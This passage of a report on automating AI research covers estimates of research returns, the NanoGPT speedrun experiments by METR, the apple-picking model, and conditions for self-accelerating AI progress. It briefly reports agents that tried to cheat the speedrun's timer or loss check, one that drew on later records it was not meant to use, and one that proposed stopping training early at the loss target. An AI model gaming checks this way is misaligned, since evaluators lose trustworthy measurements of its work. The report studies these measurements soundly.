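| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Training experience | Authors | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Solving speed | Authors | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Solving speed | Authors | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
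| Language models | Training computation | Papers | Bayesian | between 1 and 3 | above 1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, 2022–2025 | Training computation | OpenAI's staff and compute | Division | 0.96 | none | Ho and Whitfill |
| Algorithms in general | Computation on large problems | Programming jobs and degrees | Division | about 4 | none | Forethought, March |
| AI software, hardware growing | Equivalent AI copies | Mainly researchers | Judgement | none | 1–4 | Forethought, March |
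| AI software, hardware fixed | Equivalent AI copies | Mainly researchers | Judgement | none | 0.5–2 | Forethought, March |
| AI software, research automated | Equivalent AI copies | Mainly researchers | Judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought, August |

The Bayesian ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and Forethought's ranges are judgements. Most of the central values are above 1, but the table's ten rows are not all independent evidence, because Forethought's estimates for AI software rely heavily on the computer vision estimate.

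### How one growth rate can narrow r

Erdil and colleagues started with a broad prior for r, from 0.027 to 37.5. For each of their four fields, they had only one average growth rate with which to narrow it. For computer vision, that rate narrowed the range to 0.82–2.42.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months for ten years, an improvement of about 10,000-fold. Efficiency grew 1.45 times as fast as the number of authors, which implies that the number of authors grew nearly 600-fold. With that increase in authors, balanced growth would have made the software more than $10^{27}$ times as efficient if r were 10, and less than twice as efficient if r were 0.1. This single observation therefore makes both values very unlikely.

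It cannot determine r exactly, because the field may have started faster or slower than balanced growth. Let s be the starting growth rate divided by the balanced rate, $r g_I$. If effort grows at a constant rate for T years, the Jones equation gives

$$\ln\frac{A(T)}{A(0)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+s\left(e^{\lambda g_I T}-1\right)\right)$$

When s is 1, the right side is $r g_I T$. Suppose instead that β is 1 and the field's starting rate could have been anywhere from a third of the balanced rate to three times it. For computer vision, r is then between 1.28 and 1.62. For linear programming, where the number of authors grew only about fourfold in 20 years, the same range of starting rates gives an r between 0.89 and 2.2. The starting rate has less influence on r when effort grows rapidly, which helps explain why computer vision has the narrowest interval of the four.

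The estimates of λ and β individually are much less precise than the estimate of their ratio. For computer vision, the median for λ is 1.41, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.29 to 6.0, and β could be anywhere from 0.22 to 4.1. The median for λ is above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic. They hope the ratio is still reasonable even though the data are too limited to estimate each exponent separately.

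Dividing the growth rates gives 1.45 for computer vision, 1.66 for reinforcement learning, 4.17 for SAT solvers and 1.51 for linear programming. These values are close to the medians from the Bayesian method, so the method's main benefit is that it also gives a range.

### What the inputs consist of

The computer vision interval is narrow partly because of how Erdil and colleagues counted researchers. They counted only people with papers that OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, labels as both computer vision and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). Few people worked on both in 2012, so the count grew nearly 600-fold. Many of the later researchers probably came from older kinds of computer vision and brought useful knowledge with them, so the relevant research effort may have grown less than the count. If it grew 50-fold, dividing the growth rates would give an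 r of 2.4, about the top of the published interval.

The estimate for SAT solvers is the only one of the four with an interval entirely above 1, but its measure of progress is the weakest. Erdil and colleagues based it on a claim in the abstract of a 2020 paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They then made the usual assumption that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years, and used the same doubling time for the algorithms. The number of authors grew at about 8 per cent a year for SAT solvers and 7 per cent for linear programming, so nearly all the difference between the two estimates of r comes from the measure of progress.

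The reinforcement learning estimate covers just four years. It also measures sample efficiency, or how much practice a program needs to reach a given score. This could improve without the program becoming cheaper to train or run, because a program can learn from fewer games while using more computation per game.

In 2020, Tamay Besiroglu compared research effort with progress in machine learning. He measured effort by counting authors and progress by published test results, including 56 measures for computer vision. Effort grew, but progress did not visibly speed up. This suggests that each researcher was contributing a smaller percentage gain than before, as expected if β is positive. It does not show that r is below 1, because even with an r of 3, steady progress requires growing effort.

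In its summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI considers an r above 1 very plausible for software, even though the chess estimate is slightly below 1. It also notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, so software progress may depend on new hardware. Epoch AI concludes that the data are not strong evidence that software could sustain its own acceleration. Acceleration would be easier to sustain if hardware improved too.

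### Adjusting the estimates for automated research

Forethought wants to know what r would be if AI systems did all the research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed. No historical series covers that situation. Forethought's March essay gives more weight to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 than to the other estimates from Erdil and colleagues. According to the essay, preliminary work inside Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models.

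Forethought also makes a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. In a survey of many classes of algorithm, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year. From 1970 to 2014, US programming jobs grew about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science grew about 25-fold. Both correspond to growth of roughly 7 per cent a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this figure, because most programmers do not develop new algorithms and close to half of the classes hardly improved. The median class is therefore barely among those that did improve, and a slightly different selection could have given an r near zero.

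The March essay then raises its estimate for two reasons. Improvements after the initial training, such as fine-tuning and better use of tools, multiply the gains from better training. Software research also makes models more capable, not just cheaper. Forethought thinks each could raise r by up to a factor of two, and settles on a range of about 1 to 4.

With hardware fixed, Forethought lowers the range to 0.5–2, because researchers could no longer run more or larger experiments every year by buying chips. The reduction is modest because Forethought expects researchers to find ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Work on prompts and tools also needs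 relatively little computing power.

Forethought's August essay gives a separate figure for each adjustment:

| Step | Change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | none | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the initial training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
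| Improvements before automation use up easy ideas | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown found that it doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Forethought attributes the whole difference to growing hardware, but the two studies also covered different years and used different methods.

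The last step assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its physical limits when r is 1.7. Forethought assumes r falls linearly to zero as software approaches those limits, and expects progress up to 2030 to cover about three of the ten, which lowers r by 30%. Forethought calls the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty, so r could fall much sooner or stay high for longer.

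The final estimate of r, 1.2, is close to the original 1.4 only because large adjustments nearly cancel. The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9, and the downward adjustments then reduce it by about 70 per cent. Changing one adjustment can move the result across the threshold.

Forethought doubled r to account for greater capability. The factor of 2 was a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies, and that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Together, these estimates imply that doubling training efficiency is worth between one and two doublings of the number of copies, which puts Forethought's factor at the top of the range. A factor of 1 would reduce the final r to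 0.6.

The allowance for experiments is also debatable. Forethought's simulation gives researchers' work and experimental compute equal weight. With that weighting, if the two had grown equally fast in the past, stopping the growth of compute would halve r instead of reducing it by a quarter, and the final estimate would be about 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller reduction by arguing that the most useful experiments are about as large as the best models' training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories may not have been able to run more experiments of that size each year. In that case, past progress did not depend on a growing number of such experiments.

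Forethought also makes an estimate that does not convert capability into copies. It again starts from 1.4 and lowers this to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model only two- to fourfold. It then adjusts for other ways to reduce that compute, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or storing the model's numbers less precisely. This gives a range of 1 to 2, but the size of this last adjustment is again a judgement.

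In the August essay, Forethought puts the chance that progress would initially speed up after automation at about 60 per cent. This figure follows almost directly from the range it chose for r, which runs from a third of the median to three times the median, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. Its median of 1.2 puts 58 per cent of the probability above 1, while a median of 0.8 would put 40 per cent there.

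### Ho and Whitfill's case against relying on these estimates

Ho and Whitfill got central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models when they measured effort by the number of papers, with the highest estimate for language models. But they argue that the data and the equation are too weak to settle whether r is above 1.

Research effort is hard to measure partly because ideas move between fields. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network, and this technique owes a lot to computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves that research out, but adding every computer vision paper would overstate the effort, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

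Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They assumed that efficiency grew at a steady rate and used the formula

$$r = \frac{g_A}{\epsilon_K g_K+(1-\epsilon_K)g_L} = \frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3+0.33\times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Here $g_K$ is the growth rate of compute, $g_L$ is the growth rate of staff and $\epsilon_K$ is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute. They took $\epsilon_K$ from compute's share of spending, which they put between 0.59 and 0.75, but any value in this range gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99.

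The price of computing power matters more. The growth rate of 1.3 comes from OpenAI's spending, so it understates the growth in computing power if prices fell. If they fell by 30 per cent a year, r would be 0.79. Counting academic research would probably raise r, because staff and computing power have grown more slowly at universities than at OpenAI. No good record exists of how much computing power universities have used, so nobody can say which correction is larger.

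Even a correct value of r would not apply directly to automated research. With hardware fixed, only the contribution from researchers can grow. If compute has an elasticity of two-thirds, researchers have the remaining third, so the number that has to exceed 1 is

$$(1-\epsilon_K)\,r \approx \tfrac{1}{3}r$$

This correction lowers the estimate from OpenAI's figures to about 0.32, and Ho and Whitfill note that it puts all their central estimates below 1. The correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates neither confirm nor rule out.

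### Disagreements about data and disagreements about the model

Forethought's August essay and Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI start from fairly similar values of r, 1.4 and 0.96. After allowing for fixed hardware, they end at 1.2 and 0.32. In proportional terms, the difference in starting values accounts for less than a third of the final gap. The rest comes from different views about how automated research would work. Ho and Whitfill reduce r by two-thirds to account for the lack of new compute. Forethought makes smaller reductions and also raises r to account for more capable models and for improvements after the initial training. Applying those two increases to Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 would raise it to about 0.9.

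Better records of research effort and measurements of efficiency at several dates, rather than an average, could narrow the disagreement over the starting ratio. Frequent measurements would also show whether reasoning models sped up progress. If they did, that would undermine the assumption of a steady rate. Epoch AI notes in a 2026 essay that some earlier analyses relied on overly conservative estimates. Correcting these would raise r, while removing gains from larger training runs would lower it.

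More years of the same records would do little to settle the disagreement over fixed hardware, because researchers and compute have grown together throughout. They also would not show what happens when research effort grows by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Economists wrote the Jones equation for economies in which effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The equation doesn't limit how much research people can usefully do at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make years of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how fast any amount of effort can improve it. This version rules out instant progress but is harder to estimate.

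Most versions of the model treat better AI as a larger number of equal researchers, but Ho and Whitfill doubt that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve much. If greater intelligence is worth far more than additional researchers, r could be higher than estimated from the records. It could also be lower if research output is measured as intelligence rather than effective compute, because intelligence may have grown much more slowly.

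Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistical analysis of the existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* also describes the data and models as flawed, but expresses doubt that experiments in the next year or two would resolve the question, because AI systems probably cannot yet do all of AI research.

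Forethought accepts much of the criticism. In its August essay, it calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the limitations, and tells readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. It still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because the broad conclusions held up when it changed parts of the model, and because readers can enter their own values for r and the other inputs.

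This is a reasonable defence of publishing rough estimates. Writing down each adjustment lets others see which ones matter, and even poor data make values such as 0.03 or 30 hard to believe. But whether progress would speed up depends on whether the true value is above or below 1, and Forethought's median of 1.2 rounds to 1 at one significant figure.

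## Contests and experiments that measure returns directly

Much of the uncertainty about r comes from relying on records that weren't kept to measure it. Training runs grew while algorithms improved, the tests changed, and companies published little about what their research cost. A contest with a fixed task avoids some of these problems. If every entrant has to reach the same performance on the same hardware, training time measures efficiency directly, and researchers don't have to fit an equation to separate better algorithms from bigger computers. If the organisers also publish each improvement with its contributor's name, researchers can ask that person how long the work took. They can also give an AI agent the same starting code and see how far it gets on the same budget.

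### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not trained on. Contestants train it on eight Nvidia H100 chips and may change the model's design, the optimizer, the training schedule and the low-level code.

Each record is a new version of the code that beats the previous best time. Timings vary between machines, so a contestant first reruns the old record. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's rerun took 86.74 and the new code took 86.22. The new code was 0.52 seconds faster than the rerun, so the maintainer subtracted 0.52 from the official time, making the new record 85.58.

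In an April 2026 note on the contest, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A later count, through April 2026, has 82 records and 38 contributors.

METR used an AI coding assistant to classify each record by how obvious its idea was and where the idea came from. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, such as a new schedule for the batch size, together made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

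A 31-fold gain in 22 months is a factor of about 6.6 a year, much faster than most estimates for language models. But the contest began with a design close to the original GPT-2, so the early entrants were catching up with five years of published research. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, which gives a factor of about 1.6 a year. He also had AI models estimate how many operations each record used, because code that keeps the chips busier can speed up training without reducing the number of operations. Nearly all the gain since 2024 came from using fewer operations, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

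Parker Whitfill's estimate for the period since 2019 is much larger, at 707-fold, because it includes earlier software improvements that get more operations per second out of the same chip. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example of algorithmic efficiency seems to come from this estimate. METR reports that Whitfill's and Gundlach's estimates roughly agree when they count only operations, at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

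### What a 1 per cent speedup costs people

In July 2026, METR used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. Finding the horizon requires a cost curve for both the person and the agent.

For the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who held 25 of the 82 records. The contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six of these records, including failed attempts. The six records gave a combined speedup of 9.8 per cent, or 1 per cent for every 14.5 hours.

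METR also asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 per cent. For the six records with human figures, its estimates totalled 37 per cent less than those figures, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

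The correction factor is uncertain because it depends on only six records. Its 95 per cent interval, 1.07 to 2.62, corresponds to a cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. The interval does not account for roughly 500 more hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which he did not assign to any record. Spread evenly over his 18 records, those hours would add about 28 to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the entries.

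METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but these were small. Each contributor had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

### Are returns falling in the speedrun?

The effort needed for a 1 per cent speedup has stayed roughly level since January 2025, while the training time has fallen from 3 minutes to about 1.5. In the Jones equation, a β of 1 would have doubled the effort over that period. The roughly level effort instead implies a β near zero, which means a fixed team could keep improving the code at a constant percentage rate. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

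The evidence that progress still takes about the same amount of effort is also weak. Most of the effort estimates come from an AI model that read successful entries, and the code in those entries would not show whether contributors now discard more failed ideas than they used to. The two people METR interviewed said good ideas were getting scarcer but their tools and intuition were improving, and that these effects roughly cancelled out.

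One can also calculate r from METR's totals. Contributors had spent about $50,000 worth of time by record 19 and $250,000 by April 2026, a fivefold increase, while training became 2.3 times as fast. Dividing the logarithm of 2.3 by the logarithm of 5 gives an r of about 0.5. But this calculation assigns no value to research from before the contest. If the earlier work that contributors drew on was worth $1 million, cumulative effort rose only from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, and r is nearly 5. Because nobody knows how much research came before the contest, careful records of effort within it do not help much in estimating r.

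### Where agents stop being better value

For the agents' curve, METR started six AI models from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the AI model and the chips for its experiments. The agents could edit the training code but not the timer or the program that checks the loss, because some agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

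An agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had not made training any faster, while GPT-5.5 had made it about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

The expenditure horizon is the point where an agent's curve meets the human line. For Opus 4.8, this is $3,300, which would pay a person for 22 hours of work and produce a speedup of about 1.3 per cent. The table gives the horizons of the two best models under three assumptions about human costs.

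| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on the human estimate, and in the first row changing it reverses the order of the two models. The speedup at the crossing can be steadier. For Opus 4.8 it rises only from 1.3 to 1.4 per cent when the human cost rises from $2,500 to $10,000, because the agent's curve is nearly flat by then. In the first row, though, the speedup at the crossing is only 0.1 per cent.

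The curves flatten because the agents mostly made small changes to settings, and few such changes were left to find. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by changing a few numbers in different combinations. The newest models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, so each gain cost twice as much as the one before, while the cost per gain for humans stayed level.

METR's set-up was also wasteful. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, probably because the agents had constant access to so many chips. METR expects that a cheaper set-up would move the curves to the left but not raise the best speedup by much.

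The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas. Those ideas produced only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One idea he would have rejected was to stop training the first time the loss reached the target. He was most impressed by a change from GPT-5.5 that reorganised how the computer loads training text. The agent found it by timing each step.

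The starting point affects all these results. In earlier runs from record 12, an agent said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records, so METR discarded those runs. No model showed any knowledge of what came after record 78. But that record already includes changes made with AI help, so some of the ideas that agents find easily had already been used.

The experiment also did not measure how well people do when they work with AI. METR expects the combination to do better than people or AI alone in some cases, though it mentions a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed developers down.

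### The apple-picking model

An agent that can beat a person on a budget of $1,000 does not necessarily produce twice the gain when a laboratory runs it twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low apples, while a person picks slowly and reaches them all.

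Let q be the share of apples within the robot's reach, h the rate at which people find unpicked apples per dollar, and a the rate at which robots find the low ones. After spending $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on robots, the share of apples left is

$$\underbrace{q\,e^{-h x_H - a x_A}}_{\text{low apples}} + \underbrace{(1-q)\,e^{-h x_H}}_{\text{high apples}}$$

Suppose there are 100 apples and the robot can reach 40 of them. Each $1,000 spent adds 1 to the exponent for robots and 0.1 for people, so a robot initially finds low apples ten times as fast as a person does for the same money.

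| Budget | Robot alone | Person alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| $2,000 | 35 | 18 | 35 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 | 52 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 | 71 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 | 89 |

The robot's expenditure horizon is about $5,100, at which point the robot and the person would each have picked about 40 apples. Spending another $5,000 adds about 24 apples if it goes to the person and almost none if it goes to the robot.

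A sensible farmer would switch well before the horizon. The last dollar spent on the robot stops being worth more than a dollar spent on a person when robot spending reaches

$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{q(a-h)}{(1-q)h}$$

which is about $1,800 here. By then the robot has picked 33 apples, which would have cost about $4,100 with a person. The robot has therefore saved about $2,300, less than half its expenditure horizon. METR considers this saving closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

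If people pick first, the robot can take up to 40 per cent of the remaining apples, because people pick both high and low ones. If another robot has picked first, few apples are left within reach. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that agents should look much better on code that only people have optimised than on code that agents have already optimised. This may partly explain why Andrej Karpathy's agent improved his own training code by about 11 per cent in two days, far more than METR's agents achieved in the speedrun.

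In the apple-picking model, a new agent produces a burst of improvements and then stalls. People then continue at their old proportional rate, from a better starting point, until the next agent, with a longer reach, produces another burst. If AI instead multiplied researchers' productivity, progress would stay faster for as long as the AI was in use. Real progress would probably look smoother than these bursts, since companies release models often and people's discoveries give agents new things to optimise.

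In the Jones equation, a single number, A, describes the state of the technology. Cunningham and Shetty need two, because a tree with 60 apples left can be full of low apples or have none. They connect the two models by setting

$$A = \left[\ln\frac{1}{\text{share of apples left}}\right]^{1/\beta}$$

When only people pick, 1 per cent more cumulative spending always raises A by 1/β per cent, as in the Jones equation with λ = 1. When only robots pick, that percentage falls towards zero as spending grows. In the example with β at 1, robots alone can never raise A above 0.51, however much is spent on running them. An r estimated from human research may therefore be wrong for agents, unless they can eventually find everything that people can.

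Agents could still keep AI research accelerating by themselves if each improvement extended their reach far enough. Suppose improvements are apples, and each one the robot picks makes it 2 centimetres taller. If every extra centimetre brings 0.6 more apples within reach, each apple leads to 1.2 more and the process sustains itself. At 0.4 apples per centimetre, each apple would lead to only 0.8 more, and the process would die out. Nobody has measured how densely undiscovered improvements are spaced.

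The model leaves out some things that matter in a laboratory. It assumes that people cannot aim for the apples that robots miss and that nobody has to wait for experiments. The paper's estimates of current ability are also rough, putting the contribution of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. METR's later result of 22 hours is below both, though it concerns a single, heavily optimised problem.

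### Tests that vary the budget

The curves for people and agents also cross on older research tasks. In 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues published RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. They recorded 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts made some progress in 82 per cent of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24 per cent. According to *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts*, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. However, the experts gained more from extra time and narrowly overtook the agents when both had longer.

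Those agents used models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the crossing point is now only of historical interest. Cunningham and colleagues report that on recent tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still do poorly at complicated debugging. In November 2026, METR said that the abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

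Anthropic has reported Claude's results on another task, speeding up code that trains a small model. The speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. These figures compare different models, so they do not show how much more any one model would achieve with a larger budget. The speedup also depends on how inefficient the original code was. A 52-fold speedup is more than speedrun contestants achieved in two years, so the original code was probably far from optimised. The result therefore does not conflict with the 1.5 per cent that Opus 4.8 gained from record 78.

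*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) varied how much reasoning agents did while they developed models on their own. With more reasoning, the agents used more text, considered more candidate models and wrote longer programs, but performance improved on only some of the measures. For a given agent, higher cost did not consistently mean higher quality. A cost curve from one task or scoring rule may therefore be a poor guide to another.

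### Experiments that nobody has run

None of this evidence comes from a laboratory that deliberately changed its research inputs to see what happened. Ho and Whitfill have proposed experiments that would do so or come close, as have Cunningham and colleagues. None of the proposals includes a budget, but Cunningham and colleagues rank theirs by cost.

| Experiment | What it could identify | Cost |
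|---|---|---|
| Give teams random amounts of staff and compute | λ, and how well staff and compute replace each other | High |
| Do the same with AI agents in place of staff | How much extra AI labour adds when compute is fixed | Lower |
| Ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both | The same as the first experiment, in the managers' opinion | Lowest |
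| Train models with different combinations of old and new data and methods | How much of software progress is better data | Depends on model size |
| Retest methods from small training runs in larger ones | Whether cheap experiments predict expensive results | Up to that of a frontier training run |

Random allocation would rule out reverse causation, which is otherwise likely because laboratories give more people and chips to projects that look promising. If a laboratory assigns extra chips by coin toss, a difference in progress between the groups must come from the chips or from chance.

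Chance would be a serious problem if the experiment only doubled a team's staff. The table below shows how much doubling the staff would speed up progress for three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. It assumes λ is 0.5, both inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% faster | 35% faster |
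| 1 | 19% faster | 78% faster |
| 2 | 21% faster | 108% faster |

Suppose the progress of otherwise identical teams typically varies by about 50 per cent. An experiment that doubled staff would need about 1,000 teams in each group for the difference between the first and last rows to reach two standard errors. If normal teams had two people, and everyone worked for a month at $150 an hour, wages would total roughly $150 million. Comparing teams of two with teams of 20 would take about 11 teams of each size and cost about $6 million. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an experiment should change budgets by large factors.

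Varying the number of researchers is easier with AI agents, since a laboratory can run ten times as many without hiring anyone. But if the apple-picking model is right, copies of the same agent may all look for the same easy improvements, so the extra copies could achieve little even with plenty of compute. The experiment would therefore have to vary compute as well. If more compute made the extra agents productive, the bottleneck was the capacity to run experiments. If it did not, the agents had probably run out of ideas within their reach.

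Surveying managers avoids the cost of an experiment but relies on their ability to imagine a laboratory they have never run. The survey would be most useful if the managers also predicted the results of a small experiment before it took place, because the accuracy of those predictions would give some indication of how far to trust their other answers.

### From small models to large ones

One training run in the speedrun uses eight chips for less than a minute and a half, which costs about 60 cents at $3 per chip-hour. METR notes that the effect of some changes to a frontier model may be visible only after millions of dollars of training. A contest with such cheap experiments cannot show how much a shortage of experimental compute slows research, even though compute is the larger part of AI companies' research spending.

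Some ideas from the speedrun transfer to other models. Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented for it, later helped train Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. But the maintainer thought most of the agents' adjustments would be of little use for other models, and the contest's founder has said the same of some of the human records.

The contest also undervalues methods whose benefits grow with scale, which account for most of the long-run progress in language models. A method that saved 5 per cent at 124 million parameters and 80 per cent at a trillion would count as a minor record. Gundlach found similar gains on the contest's second track, but its 350-million-parameter model is less than three times the size of the first track's. Testing the same methods at the scale of the best current models would take a frontier training run, and as Ho and Whitfill point out, very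 few organisations can afford one.

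## Surveys and trials: what changes when AI does part of the research

An agent in a contest works alone on one narrow task, but in a laboratory people and AI systems share the research. A better AI system therefore speeds up progress only as far as it raises the whole laboratory's research effort. Estimates of that increase come from trials, staff surveys and companies' own counts, and range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain.

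### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep speeding up even if human staff and computing power stopped growing. In the Jones equation, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency lowers the growth rate from a given research effort by β per cent, because ideas get harder to find. But better algorithms also make the next model more capable, which adds to research effort.

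Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by $\varepsilon_{I,C}$ per cent. Research effort then rises by the product of the two, and the growth rate of efficiency rises by λ times that product. Progress speeds up if this gain is larger than the loss:

$$\lambda\,\varepsilon_{I,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > \beta$$

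Dividing both sides by β gives the feedback condition:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{I,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The product of the returns to research effort, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency must exceed 1.

The usual threshold of r = 1 applies only when the last two terms multiply to 1, so that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort. This happens if AI systems do all the research, the same chips can run 1 per cent more of them, and experimental compute does not limit them. The table shows what happens to an r of 1.5 when some of these assumptions fail.

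| Situation | Extra effort from 1% more efficiency | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research and needs no experiments | 1% | 1.5 |
| AI does all the thinking, but fixed experimental compute has half the weight | 0.5% | 0.75 |
| AI labour has a fifth of the weight | 0.2% | 0.3 |

Only the first laboratory could sustain an acceleration. In the second row, AI has replaced every researcher and progress still slows down. This is a counterexample to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion.

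The product of the last two terms can also exceed 1, because better algorithms may make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Progress could then accelerate even if r is below 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related condition by dividing the gain each improvement brings to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. Burtsev stresses that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A lab that buys twice as many chips may improve its models much faster without changing any of the three terms, and one that has just crossed the threshold may look no different from before.

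Burtsev also applies the condition to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories scores 0.8 on its own improvements and gains another 0.3 from the other's. The combined value is 1.1, so improvements amplify across the pair even though neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone.

The response of research effort to capability has the least evidence of the three terms. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost none, because studies of AI's benefits don't record how much more capable the AI became.

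### Trials with programmers

METR's 2025 trial tested AI tools from the first half of that year, so its result is now dated. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

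METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the new recruits. Both intervals include zero, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new recruits.

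METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

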